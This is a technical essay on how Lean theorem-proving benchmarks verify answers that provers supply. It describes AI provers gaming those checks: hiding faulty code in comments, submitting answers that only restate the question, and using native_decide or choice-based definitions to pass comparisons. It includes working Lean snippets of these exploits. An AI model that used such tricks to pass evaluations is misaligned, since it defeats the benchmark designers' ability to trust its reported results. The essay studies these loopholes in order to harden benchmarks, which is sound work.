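| Qwen3.6-27B, in one step | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, in one step, then repair | 70.9% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained for translation | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, in four stages | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, in four stages, then repair (Sage) | 2.7% |

Hirtz and colleagues propose a system called Sage. Its first stage turns the question into a claim, with instructions not to compute the answer. Later stages separate the assumptions from the goal, write the Lean code and tidy the file. A repair loop then runs for up to five rounds, using Lean's error messages and a model's criticism of the meaning. The paper's main comparison is 70.9% against 2.7%, both with repair. The table shows that repair made little difference to guessing and nearly all the improvement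 came with the division into stages. Hirtz and colleagues compared their quality rater with human annotators but don't report doing the same for the judge of guessed answers. Still, that judge would have to be very unreliable to produce a gap this large by mistake.

Many of the guesses were wrong. In a separate check of meaning, Gemma4-31B rejected 129 of the 300 statements from the one-step translator with repair. Qwen3.6-27B classified the rejections by reason and labeled 80.6% of them "mathematically false", or about a third of all 300 statements. Training a prover on such statements wastes compute because they have no proof.

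The score for meaning nevertheless favors guessing. The judge's instructions, which Hirtz and colleagues took from Goedel-Prover's developers, include one example of a statement approved with the answer filled in and another of a statement rejected for leaving the answer open. The one-step translator with repair, which guesses the answer, got 55.3% of its statements past both Lean and the judge on the first attempt, against 50.3% for Sage. Of Sage's 138 rejected statements, 76.8% were classed as leaving the answer open.

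The translator introduces a guessed answer before any prover sees the problem, which either makes the theorem false or gives the answer away. A restating answer comes from the prover and can occur even when the statement is a faithful translation. Preventing guesses can make restating easier. For "find n with 4ⁿ = 64²", Sage writes that exactly one such n exists, which is harmless because the obvious proof produces 6. But if the statement for a "find all" question claims that some set contains exactly the solutions, the prover can easily give the set defined by the question's own condition.

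### A list in place of a set

Hirtz and colleagues propose answer types, which they call type-theoretic locks, that are meant to force the prover to supply an explicit answer. In their main example, the lock changes two things in the existence claim about the real solutions of x² − 4 = 0.

It begins by replacing the theorem with a definition:

```lean
def roots : {S : Set ℝ // ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ S ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0} :=
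  ⟨{x | x ^ 2 - 4 = 0}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The notation `{S : Set ℝ // ...}` describes a type whose elements are pairs of a set and a proof that the set has the required property. Unlike an existence proof, a pair is ordinary data, so a grader can retrieve the answer by writing `roots.val`. The prover still only fills in one blank. However, the second line shows that the restating answer fits this type, just as it fitted the original theorem.

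The other change replaces the set with a list:

```lean
def roots : {l : List ℝ // l.Nodup ∧ ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ l ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0} :=
  ⟨[2, -2], sorry⟩
```

Here `sorry` stands for the proof about 2 and −2, and `Nodup` means the list has no repeated elements. Lean builds a list from the empty list by adding one element at a time. A condition in curly brackets is not a list, so Lean rejects it with a type error. The author can also use `Finset`, Mathlib's type of finite sets. These sets have no order or repeated elements, so `Nodup` is unnecessary.

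For a yes-or-no question about a proposition P, Hirtz and colleagues suggest the type `PSum P (¬P)`. Each element is a proof of P or a proof of "not P", labeled to show which. They also give a version with `Decidable P`, Lean's type for a procedure that settles P, but recommend a purpose-built answer type instead.

For a multiple-choice question, the answer type has the elements A, B, C and D, and a function assigns a claim to each letter. The prover supplies a letter with a proof of its claim. The printed template leaves the four claims as parameters, and the author has to replace them with the actual claims, because no function can pick a true claim from four arbitrary ones. The type doesn't require the other claims to be false, so if a translation error makes two claims true, either letter passes. For "select all that apply", the prover supplies a list of letters and has to prove that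 a letter is in the list exactly when its claim is true. If the condition covered only the letters in the list, the empty list would pass.

### Getting a list without finding its elements

Hirtz and colleagues present the locks as a design for future benchmarks, and their experiments test translators, not provers. Lean's built-in tools can open the locks if the prover may use the axiom of choice to produce data. Lean's *Init.Classical* contains a version of the axiom, `Classical.indefiniteDescription`, that takes a proof that some x has a property and returns such an x paired with a proof that it has the property.

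For the equation x² − 4 = 0, the prover needs to know only that there are finitely many solutions:

```lean
noncomputable def roots (fin : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 - 4 = 0}.Finite) :
    {l : List ℝ // l.Nodup ∧ ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ l ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0} :=
  ⟨fin.toFinset.toList, fin.toFinset.nodup_toList, fun x => by simp⟩
```

The argument `fin` is a proof that the solution set is finite, which follows from the general theorem that a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots. According to the Mathlib source on LeanSearch, a search site for Lean, `Set.Finite.toFinset` uses choice to get the finite set. `Finset.toList` then uses choice again to put the elements in some order. The result has the right type and contains 2 and −2, but the prover never found them. If the answer had to be a `Finset` instead, the prover could do the same thing by stopping after `toFinset`.

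The yes-or-no lock is even weaker, because the prover doesn't have to prove anything about the question. A comment in the `PSum` template credits Lean's kernel with preventing appeals to the law of excluded middle, but the kernel accepts this:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def verdict (P : Prop) : PSum P (¬P) :=
  if h : P then .inl h else .inr h
```

The definition works for every proposition. It takes the "yes" branch if P is true and the "no" branch otherwise, without determining which.

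Both definitions need the keyword `noncomputable`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *lean.dependsOnNoncomputable*, Lean requires it whenever a definition depends on something with no executable code, and choice has none. A checker that bans the keyword therefore rejects both shortcuts. Hirtz and colleagues call for this ban in a comment in the first multiple-choice template and in a note on `Decidable`, which warns that classical logic fills the slot if the keyword is available. The list and `PSum` templates need the ban just as much.

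A stricter type cannot replace the ban. If the author also required increasing order, the list obtained by choice would equal [−2, 2], so no condition on the list could accept one and reject the other.

The ban alone has no effect on slots that hold a set or a proposition. Lean erases propositions when it compiles a definition, and a set is a function that returns propositions, so nothing remains that could lack code. For example, the answer {x | x² = 4} compiles without the keyword. "Find all" questions therefore need both the list and the ban.

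### Why an axiom report is not a substitute

The note on `Decidable` suggests forbidding noncomputable definitions or classical axioms, or else auditing the submission with `#print axioms`. An audit that rejects every use of the axiom of choice is much too strict. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains that classical principles such as excluded middle do not stop Lean from compiling a definition unless the definition uses them to construct data. The axiom report does not show whether they were used that way.

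The Lean Language Reference has an example in the same format as the locks. The function `nextOdd` takes a number k and returns the next odd number, which may be k itself, paired with a proof that this number is odd and equals k or k + 1. Lean can run the function, which gives 5 for both 4 and 5. But `#print axioms nextOdd` lists `Classical.choice`, because the proof in the pair uses excluded middle. *minFac is computable but depends on choice* (Spiegel, 2025) reports the same behavior in Mathlib's function for the smallest prime factor of a number, where Lean lists choice among the axioms but can still evaluate the function at 9.

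For x² − 4 = 0, auditing the list [2, −2] separately from its proof would not help, because even the real number 2 relies on proofs that use the axiom of choice.

### Legitimate answers that a ban rejects

A ban on noncomputable definitions also rejects many good answers. For the equation x² − 2 = 0, the expected list would be [√2, −√2], but Mathlib's square root is noncomputable. So is π, which Mathlib defines as twice a zero of the cosine function obtained by choice. Even 1/2 is rejected when the answer type is the real numbers, because Lean has no executable division for them. A program would first have to establish that the divisor is not 0, and no program can do that for every real number. An author who expects a fraction can avoid the problem by using the rational numbers as the answer type.

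Where the answer may contain square roots or π, a list of permitted functions works better. Sun and colleagues permit `Real.sqrt`, `Real.pi` and `Real.exp` in answers that may contain arithmetic, and exclude the infimum. A prover can then answer √2 but not "the infimum of the set in the question". For sets they keep two lists, one that permits finite sets and intervals and another that also permits set-builder notation. Of the 45 Putnam problems whose permitted functions they had to correct by hand, 20 needed set-builder notation and 25 needed "for all" or "there exists", with some overlap. Once these are permitted, a prover may be able to give the question's own condition as the answer using only permitted functions.

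Infinite solution sets do not fit into a list, and Hirtz and colleagues restrict the lock to finite ones in a footnote. It is easy to apply the lock to an infinite set by mistake. One of their own sample questions asks for all pairs of integers with x³ + y³ = (x + y)². Every pair (n, −n) is a solution, because both sides are 0, and there are five more: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). With a list as the answer type, this problem would have no valid answer. Where the lock does fit, it reveals to the prover that the solution set is finite, which is a substantial hint in some problems.

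A prover can still smuggle the answer if the author instead asks for a sequence that runs through all the solutions. The prover can go through all pairs of integers in a fixed order and replace every pair that is not a solution with (0, 0). Lean can compute this sequence, so the ban does not exclude it, even though the only solution the prover has found is (0, 0).

### Programs that nobody has run

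Computable answers can restate the question too. Consider the search for the least natural number with some property. The infimum is noncomputable, as ooovi (2025), in *making sInf computable*, a newcomer on the Lean forum, found when trying to compute the smallest element of a set. Mathlib has a computable alternative, `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest number with a property if Lean can test the property for each number and the prover shows that some number has it. Mathlib also supplies the proof that this number is the least element. Together they fill a locked slot for any such question:

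```lean
def least (p : ℕ → Prop) [DecidablePred p] (h : ∃ n, p n) :
    {n : ℕ // IsLeast {n | p n} n} :=
  ⟨Nat.find h, Nat.isLeast_find h⟩
```

In the AIME problem about the isosceles triangle, the prover would have to do a little more than with the infimum. The formal condition requires suitable natural numbers y and z to exist, and Lean can't test that by trying every possibility. But the condition also requires y to be less than 2x, and the equation z²(2x + y) = xy² makes z less than y. With these bounds, Lean can test each x, and the search must end because the triangle with sides 490, 490 and 20 meets the condition. The submission compiles, has the type of a natural number and doesn't contain 245.

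Counting questions have the same weakness. Mathlib defines `Nat.count`, which counts the numbers below a bound that have a given property, so a prover could answer "how many primes are there below 10,000?" with the computable expression `Nat.count Nat.Prime 10000` instead of the expected 1229. In the permutation problem, the ban rules out an answer written with `Set.ncard` but not one written as the size of a filtered finite set.

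In these cases a grader can at least run the submitted program and get a number. Whether that deserves credit depends on the purpose of the problem, since the prover has reduced it to a finite search but left the search to the grader. Sometimes the reduction is the hard part. A prover that shows that every integer solution of an equation lies between −100 and 100 may have done most of the work. But running the program may also be hopeless:

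```lean
def answer : Decidable (Nat.Prime (2 ^ 127 - 1)) := inferInstance
```

`inferInstance` retrieves Mathlib's general test for prime numbers, which looks for the smallest factor by trial division. Lean can compile the definition, so it complies with the ban, but running it would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ divisions, or two centuries at a billion per second. The number is prime, but the submission doesn't show that.

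Functions are harder to protect because a recursive definition is a computable answer. Problem A1 of the 1990 Putnam competition, which Sun and colleagues use as an example, defines a sequence by T₀ = 2, T₁ = 3, T₂ = 6 and

Tₙ = (n + 4)Tₙ₋₁ − 4nTₙ₋₂ + (4n − 8)Tₙ₋₃.

The problem asks for a formula Tₙ = Aₙ + Bₙ in which A and B are well-known sequences. The answer is n! + 2ⁿ. The slot in the formal version holds two functions from the natural numbers to the integers, and the theorem requires T to be their sum. A prover could define A by the recursion in the question and set B to 0. Lean can compute both functions, and a routine induction proves the theorem. The formal statement omits the condition that the sequences be "well-known", which seems hard to formalize. The list of permitted functions for this problem includes factorials and powers but no operator for recursion, so Sun and colleagues'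 check would reject this answer.

### Which slot for which question

If a benchmark is meant to test only proofs, the simplest option is to write the correct answer into the statement, which leaves nothing to smuggle. The recommendations below are for benchmarks where the prover must find the answer. They apply both to placeholder definitions and to answers paired with proofs. Each condition applies to how the prover writes the answer, unless the condition has to be part of the theorem. For most numerical answers, requiring digits makes a ban on `noncomputable` unnecessary.

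| Kind of question | Recommended slot | Extra condition | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number or fraction | ℕ, ℤ or ℚ | Digits only, with a sign or fraction bar where needed | Rejects a correct answer too large to write out, such as 2 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Number with roots or π | ℝ | Only functions from a permitted list | Unsimplified expressions pass |
| Finite set | `List` with `Nodup`, or `Finset` | Every element written out, in the form required for a single number | The type reveals that the set is finite |
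| Infinite family | `Set` | A person reads the answer, or a program compares it with a reference answer | The question's own condition always has the right type |
| Function | A function type | Only functions from a permitted list, and no recursion | Rejects a correct answer that needs an unlisted function |
| Yes or no | `Bool`, with a theorem that the answer is `true` exactly when the claim holds | The answer is the word `true` or `false` | Errors in the statement of the claim |
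| Smallest or largest value | The number type that fits the value | The theorem requires the value to be possible and the best; the answer meets the condition for its number type | If the theorem omits either requirement, wrong numbers pass |

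## Comparing the submitted answer with a known one

If a problem's author knows the answer, a program can compare it with whatever the solver puts in the slot. Comparing only the text rejects restating answers, but it also rejects 10/20 when the reference answer is 1/2. Accepting any proof that the two answers are equal lets restating answers through, because they do equal the reference answer and a strong enough prover can prove it. The methods in use accept a proof of equality only if it is easy, and they differ in what counts as easy.

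### The two stages of Fine-Eval

CombiBench's scoring method is called Fine-Eval, for "Fill-in-the-blank in Lean Evaluation". A language model receives the formal problem and returns a complete Lean file. A program deletes the comments and then tests four conditions:

1. The file contains no `sorry`.
2. The file defines no new axioms.
3. Lean compiles the file without errors.
4. Apart from whatever replaced each `sorry`, the file matches the original problem exactly.

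The program deletes the comments because models had used them to cheat. Liu shows an attempt at a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad in which the model hid faulty code inside comments. Lean ignores comments, so the file compiled, and the evaluation wrongly counted the problem as proved.

A file that fails any of the conditions scores nothing. If it passes, the program compares the submitted answer with the reference answer as text. If they match, the model has solved the problem. If they differ, the program asks Lean to prove them equal:

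```lean
example : imo_2006_p2_solution = ground_truth := by
  try rfl
  try norm_num
```

Here `ground_truth` stands for the reference answer, `norm_num` is a tactic that evaluates numerical expressions, and `try` lets Lean carry on when a tactic fails. If the equality is still unproved, the model receives it in the second stage as a new problem and has to prove it under the same four conditions. The two stages together count as one attempt.

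Liu illustrates the procedure with a model that answers 10/20 where the reference answer is 1/2. The texts differ, so the exact match fails. The two tactics also fail in this example, and the model then proves 10/20 = 1/2 in the second stage. A real case would rarely reach that stage, because `norm_num` proves this equality by itself for rational or real numbers.

A comparison can accept a wrong answer if the slot has the wrong type. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so in a slot for natural numbers, 10/20 and 1/2 are both 0, and `rfl` proves them equal. `rfl` would also prove that 1/3 equals 1/2. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists similar behavior, such as 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers, among the common defects of Lean benchmarks.

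Liu also offers a one-stage version, which tries only `rfl` if the exact match fails. This version needs only one call to the model and fits more easily into other software, but it is stricter. Liu, Zheng and colleagues point out that even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are not definitionally equal as real numbers. The one-stage version would reject 10/20 in place of 1/2 when the answer has to be a real number.

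In 2025 Liu ran both versions on ten models and got identical results. Liu infers that models' answers are usually either completely right or completely wrong, so flexible checking matters less for now. The evidence for this is thin, because no model solved more than 7 of the 100 problems, so few answers can have reached the comparison. Some later evaluations avoid the question. *VERITAS* (2026), for example, uses only the 55 CombiBench problems that state a theorem to prove.

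### Why the second proof may have at most 42 characters

The second stage shows the model the reference answer, which a model could exploit. It could submit an answer that merely restates the problem, prove it trivially, and do the mathematics only after seeing the reference answer. Proving that "the number of permutations that move every even number" equals 24024 is the same task as solving the problem with the answer given, so the model would get credit for finding a number it had been shown.

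Fine-Eval therefore limits the second proof to 42 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. That is enough for a routine simplification such as `norm_num [brualdi_ch6_11_solution]`, which unfolds the submitted answer and takes 33 characters, but not for a written-out inclusion-exclusion argument.

But a short proof can set off a long computation. The tactic `native_decide` compiles a claim into a program, runs it and accepts the result. Its name has 13 characters, and it is enough to get an unevaluated count through the second stage:

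```lean
abbrev brualdi_ch6_11_solution : ℕ :=
  (Finset.univ.filter fun σ : Equiv.Perm (Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8) =>
    ∀ i : Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8, Even i.val → σ i ≠ i).card

example : brualdi_ch6_11_solution = 24024 := by native_decide
```

Lean checks all 40,320 permutations and finds that 24,024 qualify. Liu prints a proof that shows this works. Kimina-Prover, the strongest model in the 2025 tests, solved the same problem by rewriting it as the size of this filtered set and then calling `native_decide`. Its proofs of two other counting problems end the same way. None of the four conditions excludes `native_decide`. The tactic relies on an extra axiom, but that axiom comes with Lean, so the submission does not define a new one.

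Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning or restricting `native_decide` because it extends trust from the kernel to Lean's whole compiler, where known bugs have led to proofs of false statements. A ban would also close this route through the second stage. The ordinary `decide`, which has the kernel do the computation, would still work for small counts.

The limit can also exclude legitimate answers. To prove that √180/2 equals 3√5, a model has to write 180 as 6² · 5 and take the 6 out of the root. This is one line of school algebra, but the Lean proof may well need more than 42 characters.

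### A comparison limited to five tactics

*Beyond Theorem Proving*, from May 2025, drops the second stage and restricts the tactics instead. Liu, Zheng and colleagues call their method Restricted Propositional Equivalence. Lean can check that an answer satisfies the problem's conditions, but their definition of a correct answer also requires it to match human intuition. That depends on qualities such as simplicity and elegance, which they consider too complicated to model directly. A person wrote the reference answer, so it presumably has these qualities, and an answer close to it should have them too. An easy proof of equality is a sign that two answers are close.

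An answer passes if Lean can prove it equal to the reference answer, given the variables and hypotheses of the problem, with these tactics:

| Tactic | What it does |
|---|---|
| `rfl` | Proves equalities that hold by unfolding definitions and computing |
| `norm_num` | Evaluates and simplifies numerical expressions |
| `ring_nf` | Puts expressions built from sums and products into a standard form |
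| `rw_search` | Rewrites repeatedly with equalities from Mathlib |
| `aesop` | Searches for a proof by simplification and basic logical steps |

Lean tries them in this order, and each tactic starts from what the previous one left. The solver takes no part in the comparison and never receives the reference answer, so there is nothing to elicit from it and no need to limit length.

The restriction is essential because a comparison that allowed any proof would accept answers that only restate the problem. Requiring definitional equality would be too strict, as 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 show. *ProofBridge* (2025) makes the same compromise when it compares machine-translated theorems with reference versions. It accepts a pair if both statements reduce to the same form or if a fixed set of tactics can prove them equivalent.

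Sun and colleagues check an answer's value and form separately. To check the value, they use automatic tactics and language models trained as provers to search for a proof, of any difficulty, that the answer equals the reference answer. This test alone would accept answers that merely restate the problem, but they also screen the answer's form using a list of permitted constants. They apply the value test only where the correct answer is unique or the problem asks for all solutions.

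Any comparison inside Lean can avoid two errors made by the usual programs for marking informal answers. Text matching treats [0, 1] and "the set of real x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1" as different, although Lean can prove them equal. Numerical comparison can accept 0.99999997 for 1, although Lean cannot prove those equal.

### The validation on 300 answers

Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 300 random examples from xVerify, a dataset of language models' answers that people have marked right or wrong. A program called xFinder extracted the final answer from each model's solution. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a Lean statement that this answer equals the reference answer, and the method tried to prove it using the five tactics.

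Every answer the method accepted was right (100% precision), and it accepted 97.18% of the right answers (recall). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.9732. These figures fit a sample of 142 right answers and 158 wrong ones in which the method accepted 138 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

Only one of the four mistakes happened because the tactics were too weak: they failed to prove that x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 and x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 are equivalent. In another case, the model answered 0.4667 and the reference answer was 7/15. The human marker accepted the rounding, but the two numbers are not equal. In the other two cases, xFinder had extracted an intermediate result.

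This is good evidence that the method recognizes correct answers in unfamiliar notation, but only weak evidence that it prevents smuggling. The 300 answers came from models answering ordinary questions in words and formulas, not trying to get past a proof checker. The wrong answers were presumably ordinary mistakes, with values different from the reference answers. Lean cannot prove that two different values are equal, whatever tactics it uses, so an unrestricted comparison should also have reached 100% precision on such answers, provided that DeepSeek-V3 translated them correctly. The restriction is meant to stop answers that restate the problem and so have the right value, but the validation did not test it on a sample of those.

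### What the comparison rejected in 2025

The same paper contains experiments in which provers had to find their own answers, a setting that Liu, Zheng and colleagues call Formal Problem-Solving (FPS). The prover can fill in the blank for the answer explicitly, or Lean fills it in when a proof step determines the answer.

In one problem, Frank scored 232 points on a test after answering 80 questions, with 5 points for each correct answer and −2 for each incorrect one. The goal is `correct = ?w`, where `?w` is the blank. DeepSeekProver-V1.5 derived `correct = 56` in several steps and used this as the proof. Lean then set the blank to 56.

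The mechanism is convenient, but it can produce a restating answer from a single step. Another problem asks for the integral of log(x + 1)/(x² + 1) from 0 to 1, which is π log 2/8:

```lean
example : ∃ a : ℝ,
    (∫ x in (0 : ℝ)..1, Real.log (x + 1) / (x ^ 2 + 1)) = a := by
  apply Exists.intro
  exact rfl
```

Here `rfl` makes the two sides equal by setting the blank to the integral itself. `rfl` is a sensible first thing to try on an equality, so a model can smuggle an answer this way without any strategy.

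The experiments used three sets of problems. FormalMath500 has 387 problems from MATH500, a collection of school competition problems, and leaves out geometry, counting and probability. MiniF2F-Solving has 375 problems rewritten from MiniF2F, and PutnamBench-Solving has 324 rewritten from PutnamBench. InternLM2.5-StepProver and LeanSTaR built proofs step by step with a search budget of 600. DeepSeekProver-V1.5 and TheoremLlama wrote whole proofs with a budget of 128. As a control, the experiments also tested each model on proving the theorems with the reference answers filled in.

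| Problems | Model (2025) | Solved | Proved an answer that failed the comparison | Proved with the answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath500 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 23.77% | 19.38% | 47.55% |
| | LeanSTaR | 23.51% | 20.93% | 43.41% |
| | DeepSeekProver-V1.5 | 22.22% | 14.47% | 46.51% |
| | TheoremLlama | 16.02% | 15.50% | 4.39% |
| MiniF2F-Solving | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 27.47% | 13.60% | 50.67% |
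| | LeanSTaR | 24.27% | 14.40% | 49.33% |
| | DeepSeekProver-V1.5 | 22.40% | 10.93% | 53.60% |
| | TheoremLlama | 13.07% | 8.80% | 7.73% |
| PutnamBench-Solving | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 0.00% | 28.09% | 1.54% |
| | LeanSTaR | 0.00% | 41.05% | 0.93% |
| | DeepSeekProver-V1.5 | 0.31% | 22.22% | 1.54% |
| | TheoremLlama | 0.00% | 16.67% | 0.31% |

The Putnam rows show how misleading it can be to check only the proof. Depending on the model, between 16.67% and 41.05% of the 324 problems received an answer that had a valid proof but failed the comparison, and no model solved more than one problem (0.31%). A benchmark that relied on Lean alone would have credited LeanSTaR with 133 problems, when it had solved none.

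The distortion is less obvious on FormalMath500 because real solutions are mixed in. If no problem counts in both columns, Lean accepted an answer from LeanSTaR for 44.44% of the problems, slightly more than the 43.41% the model could prove when given the correct answer. Without the comparison with known answers, finding and proving an answer would have looked no harder for the model than proving one it was given.

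In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Liu, Zheng and colleagues stress that solving is much harder than proving, and speak of an "alignment tax" in moving from loose checking to answers that suit people. For the two step-by-step provers, the share of rejected answers is large enough to account for much of the gap between the "solved" and "answer given" columns. TheoremLlama is an exception on both of the easier sets, where it solved more problems than it could prove when given the answer. Liu, Zheng and colleagues say they double-checked this result, but they don't explain it.

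### How many rejected answers restated the question

The paper does not report how many of these rejected answers restated the question. Its appendix discusses four rejections, all from a variant of the method that produced very few rejections. Three of the four answers restated the question. For the inequality x² − 5x + 6 > 0, the submitted answer was the set of x that satisfy it, and for a triple sum equal to 17/21, it was the sum itself. For a Putnam problem about which sets can be the range of a polynomial in two variables, it was the set of ranges of such polynomials, while the reference answer lists single points, half-lines with or without their endpoint, and the whole line. The fourth answer, √180/2 for 3√5, had the right value and only needed simplifying.

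The direct evidence is three out of four, from a sample too small and unusual to support a percentage. The table offers better, though indirect, evidence. LeanSTaR proved the theorem for only 3 Putnam problems when it was given the correct answer, but for 133 when it could choose the answer. If those 133 had been honest answers in unusual notation, proving the theorems would have required roughly the same mathematics as when the answer was given, which the model could rarely do. Most of the answers must therefore have made the theorem easier, either by restating the question or by exploiting a loose statement.

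Newer models have the same problem. In 2026 Sun and colleagues counted proofs that Lean accepted but whose answers used constants outside the permitted list. On 346 PutnamBench problems, GPT-5.4 produced 134 of these and 8 acceptable solutions, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B produced 99 and 7. Sun and colleagues don't sort the rejected answers either, but they print one of GPT-5.4's. Problem B2 of the 2023 Putnam competition asks for the smallest possible number of ones in the binary form of 2023n, where n is a positive integer. The answer is 3, but GPT-5.4 submitted the infimum of that count over all positive n, so the statement to prove became an equality between two identical expressions.

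Restricted Propositional Equivalence would very probably reject that answer too. The infimum has no executable code, so `rfl` cannot evaluate it. Proving that it equals 3 requires a multiple of 2023 with three ones and a proof that no multiple has fewer. None of the five tactics is likely to find those.

### Deriving the answer forwards

Liu, Zheng and colleagues also tried to reduce smuggling by changing how the solver works. In Deductive FPS (D-FPS), the answer is a proposition that must be equivalent to the condition in the question. Lean splits the equivalence into two directions. In the forward direction, the solver assumes the condition and derives consequences until one can serve as the answer. In the backward direction, it proves that the answer implies the condition.

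One of the paper's examples is a sequence in which every term from the third on is the sum of the previous two. The seventh term is 42 and the ninth is 110, and the problem asks for the fourth. The solver may assume that a number called `answer` equals the fourth term. It computes the eighth term as 110 − 42 = 68, the sixth as 68 − 42 = 26, the fifth as 42 − 26 = 16 and the fourth as 26 − 16 = 10. It then proves `answer = 10` and submits the proof, which fills the blank with that proposition.

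The forward direction shows that no other answer is possible. This is enough if the problem has exactly one answer, but if it has several, false candidates can remain. For example, a solver can validly derive "x is 2, −2 or 3" from x² = 4, and only the backward direction would show that 3 is not a solution. The experiments ran only the forward direction and relied on the comparison with the reference answer to catch false candidates.

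The solver was DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, given ten worked examples in its prompt and allowed 16 attempts. In one setup it wrote the formal proof directly. In the other, which the paper calls Hybrid CoT, it alternated between informal reasoning and formal steps.

| Problems | Method (2025) | Solved | Proved an answer that failed the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath500 | Direct | 13.70% | 0.00% |
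| | Hybrid CoT | 15.50% | 1.03% |
| MiniF2F-Solving | Direct | 21.87% | 0.00% |
| | Hybrid CoT | 21.60% | 0.00% |
| PutnamBench-Solving | Direct | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Hybrid CoT | 0.00% | 0.31% |

Rejected answers almost disappeared, but the best solve rates fell from 23.77% to 15.50% on FormalMath500 and from 27.47% to 21.87% on MiniF2F-Solving. Liu, Zheng and colleagues expected the lower solve rates, since D-FPS imposes more constraints and is less like the theorem proving that models were trained on. They suggest that provers trained on ordinary theorems have learned to supply any term of the right type, which works for a proof but is harmful when the term is the answer.

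The experiment also replaced specialized provers with a general model, cut the number of attempts and added ten examples of properly finished answers, so it is hard to say how much of the change is due to working forwards. The format still allows smuggling, since the solver can submit the question's condition unchanged. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything like this, but a model trained with the check as its reward might learn to do it.

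A low rate of rejected answers also doesn't mean the answers were good. Liu, Zheng and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by cause. On PutnamBench-Solving, the answer was wrong in 64.70% of failures in the direct setup and 54.91% in the hybrid setup. In a further 8.47% and 22.76%, respectively, the answer did not concern the quantity in question. On the two easier sets, about 70% or more of the failures were proofs that Lean rejected.

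D-FPS solved different problems from the other methods. The step-by-step and whole-proof provers had 60.53% of their solved problems in common, while each shared 40% or less with D-FPS's hybrid setup. On problems that all three methods solved, two preference models, which predict which of two texts a person would like better, also favored the D-FPS proofs, though no people rated them.

Because the rejection rate is low, Liu, Zheng and colleagues hope that D-FPS could produce trustworthy answers even where no reference answer exists. The experiments provide some evidence for this in a prompted model that has no incentive to cheat, but no evidence for a model under pressure to pass.

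### Correct answers that a comparison rejects

More automation would fix some false rejections, like the one of x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0, but no tactic can prevent those that result from comparing with a single reference answer. One sample problem in *Beyond Theorem Proving* is to find a Fermat number (a number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1) that is not prime. The reference answer is n = 5. n = 6 also gives a composite number, but a solver that submits 6 with a valid proof fails because 6 does not equal 5. For such problems, a proof of the theorem already shows that the answer meets every condition in the question, so only the form of the answer needs checking.

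Even a problem with essentially one answer can have several correct submissions. In Problem A1 of the 1990 Putnam competition, whose answer is n! + 2ⁿ, the answer slot holds the two sequences as an ordered pair. If the reference answer lists n! first, a solver that lists 2ⁿ first can give an equally good answer with a valid proof, but its pair will not equal the reference. An author can prevent the mismatch by fixing the order in the problem or by storing both orders as reference answers.

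The tactics also determine how simplified an answer must be, and they do so inconsistently. Restricted Propositional Equivalence rejected √180/2 for 3√5, but it would accept cos(π/3) for 1/2 because `norm_num` automatically applies Mathlib's rule for that equality. A person might well consider cos(π/3) less simplified than √180/2. Mathlib also keeps changing, and a new simplification rule can turn a rejection into an acceptance, so scores are comparable only if the evaluations used the same version.

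The reference answer can also be wrong. One published example from FormalMath500 asks the solver to add up the proper divisors of 284, then add up the proper divisors of the result. The first sum is 220 and the second is 284, so the correct answer is 284. The formal version stops after the first sum and gives 220 as the reference answer. A solver that correctly answers 284 therefore fails both the proof and the comparison.

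### Unsolved answers that a comparison accepts

The opposite error, accepting an answer that only restates the problem, arises because `rfl` and `norm_num` evaluate expressions. MiniF2F-Solving includes the problem of finding the last digit of 16¹⁷ · 17¹⁸ · 18¹⁹. The formal version asks for a natural number equal to the remainder of this product on division by 10, and the reference answer is 8. A solver can submit the unevaluated remainder expression as its answer. The theorem is then trivial to prove, and the comparison with the reference answer also succeeds because Lean evaluates the expression to 8.

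The same can happen with a finite count. Suppose a problem asks how many natural numbers below 20, including 0, are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 9, and a solver could submit the count without evaluating it:

```lean
example : ((Finset.range 20).filter
    fun n => n % 3 = 0 ∨ n % 5 = 0).card = 9 := by
  rfl
```

Lean tests the twenty numbers one by one and confirms the equality. Even the strict one-stage version of Fine-Eval would accept this answer. But the comparison fails if the solver writes the count using `Set.ncard`, which has no executable code for `rfl` to run. It can also fail when the count is large, because the computation exceeds Lean's limits.

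The same behavior is an advantage in other settings. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) compares machine-written definitions with reference definitions after fully reducing both, so that two programs that compute the same thing count as the same. That is reasonable for a definition, whose purpose is to compute the right thing, but when a problem asks for an answer, doing the computation may be the task.

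Adding tactics to avoid false rejections makes false acceptances more likely. In the problem about Frank's test, the blank comes after the variables, so a prover could fill it with the variable `correct`, in effect answering that Frank got as many questions right as he got right. The comparison would then have to prove `correct = 56` from the hypotheses. The five permitted tactics are not designed to solve systems of linear equations and should fail. Lean's tactic for linear arithmetic, `omega`, succeeds at once:

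```lean
example (correct incorrect : ℕ)
    (h₁ : correct + incorrect = 80)
    (h₂ : 5 * correct - 2 * incorrect = 232) : correct = 56 := by
  omega
```

An evaluator who added `omega` to recognize more honest answers would also accept this one.

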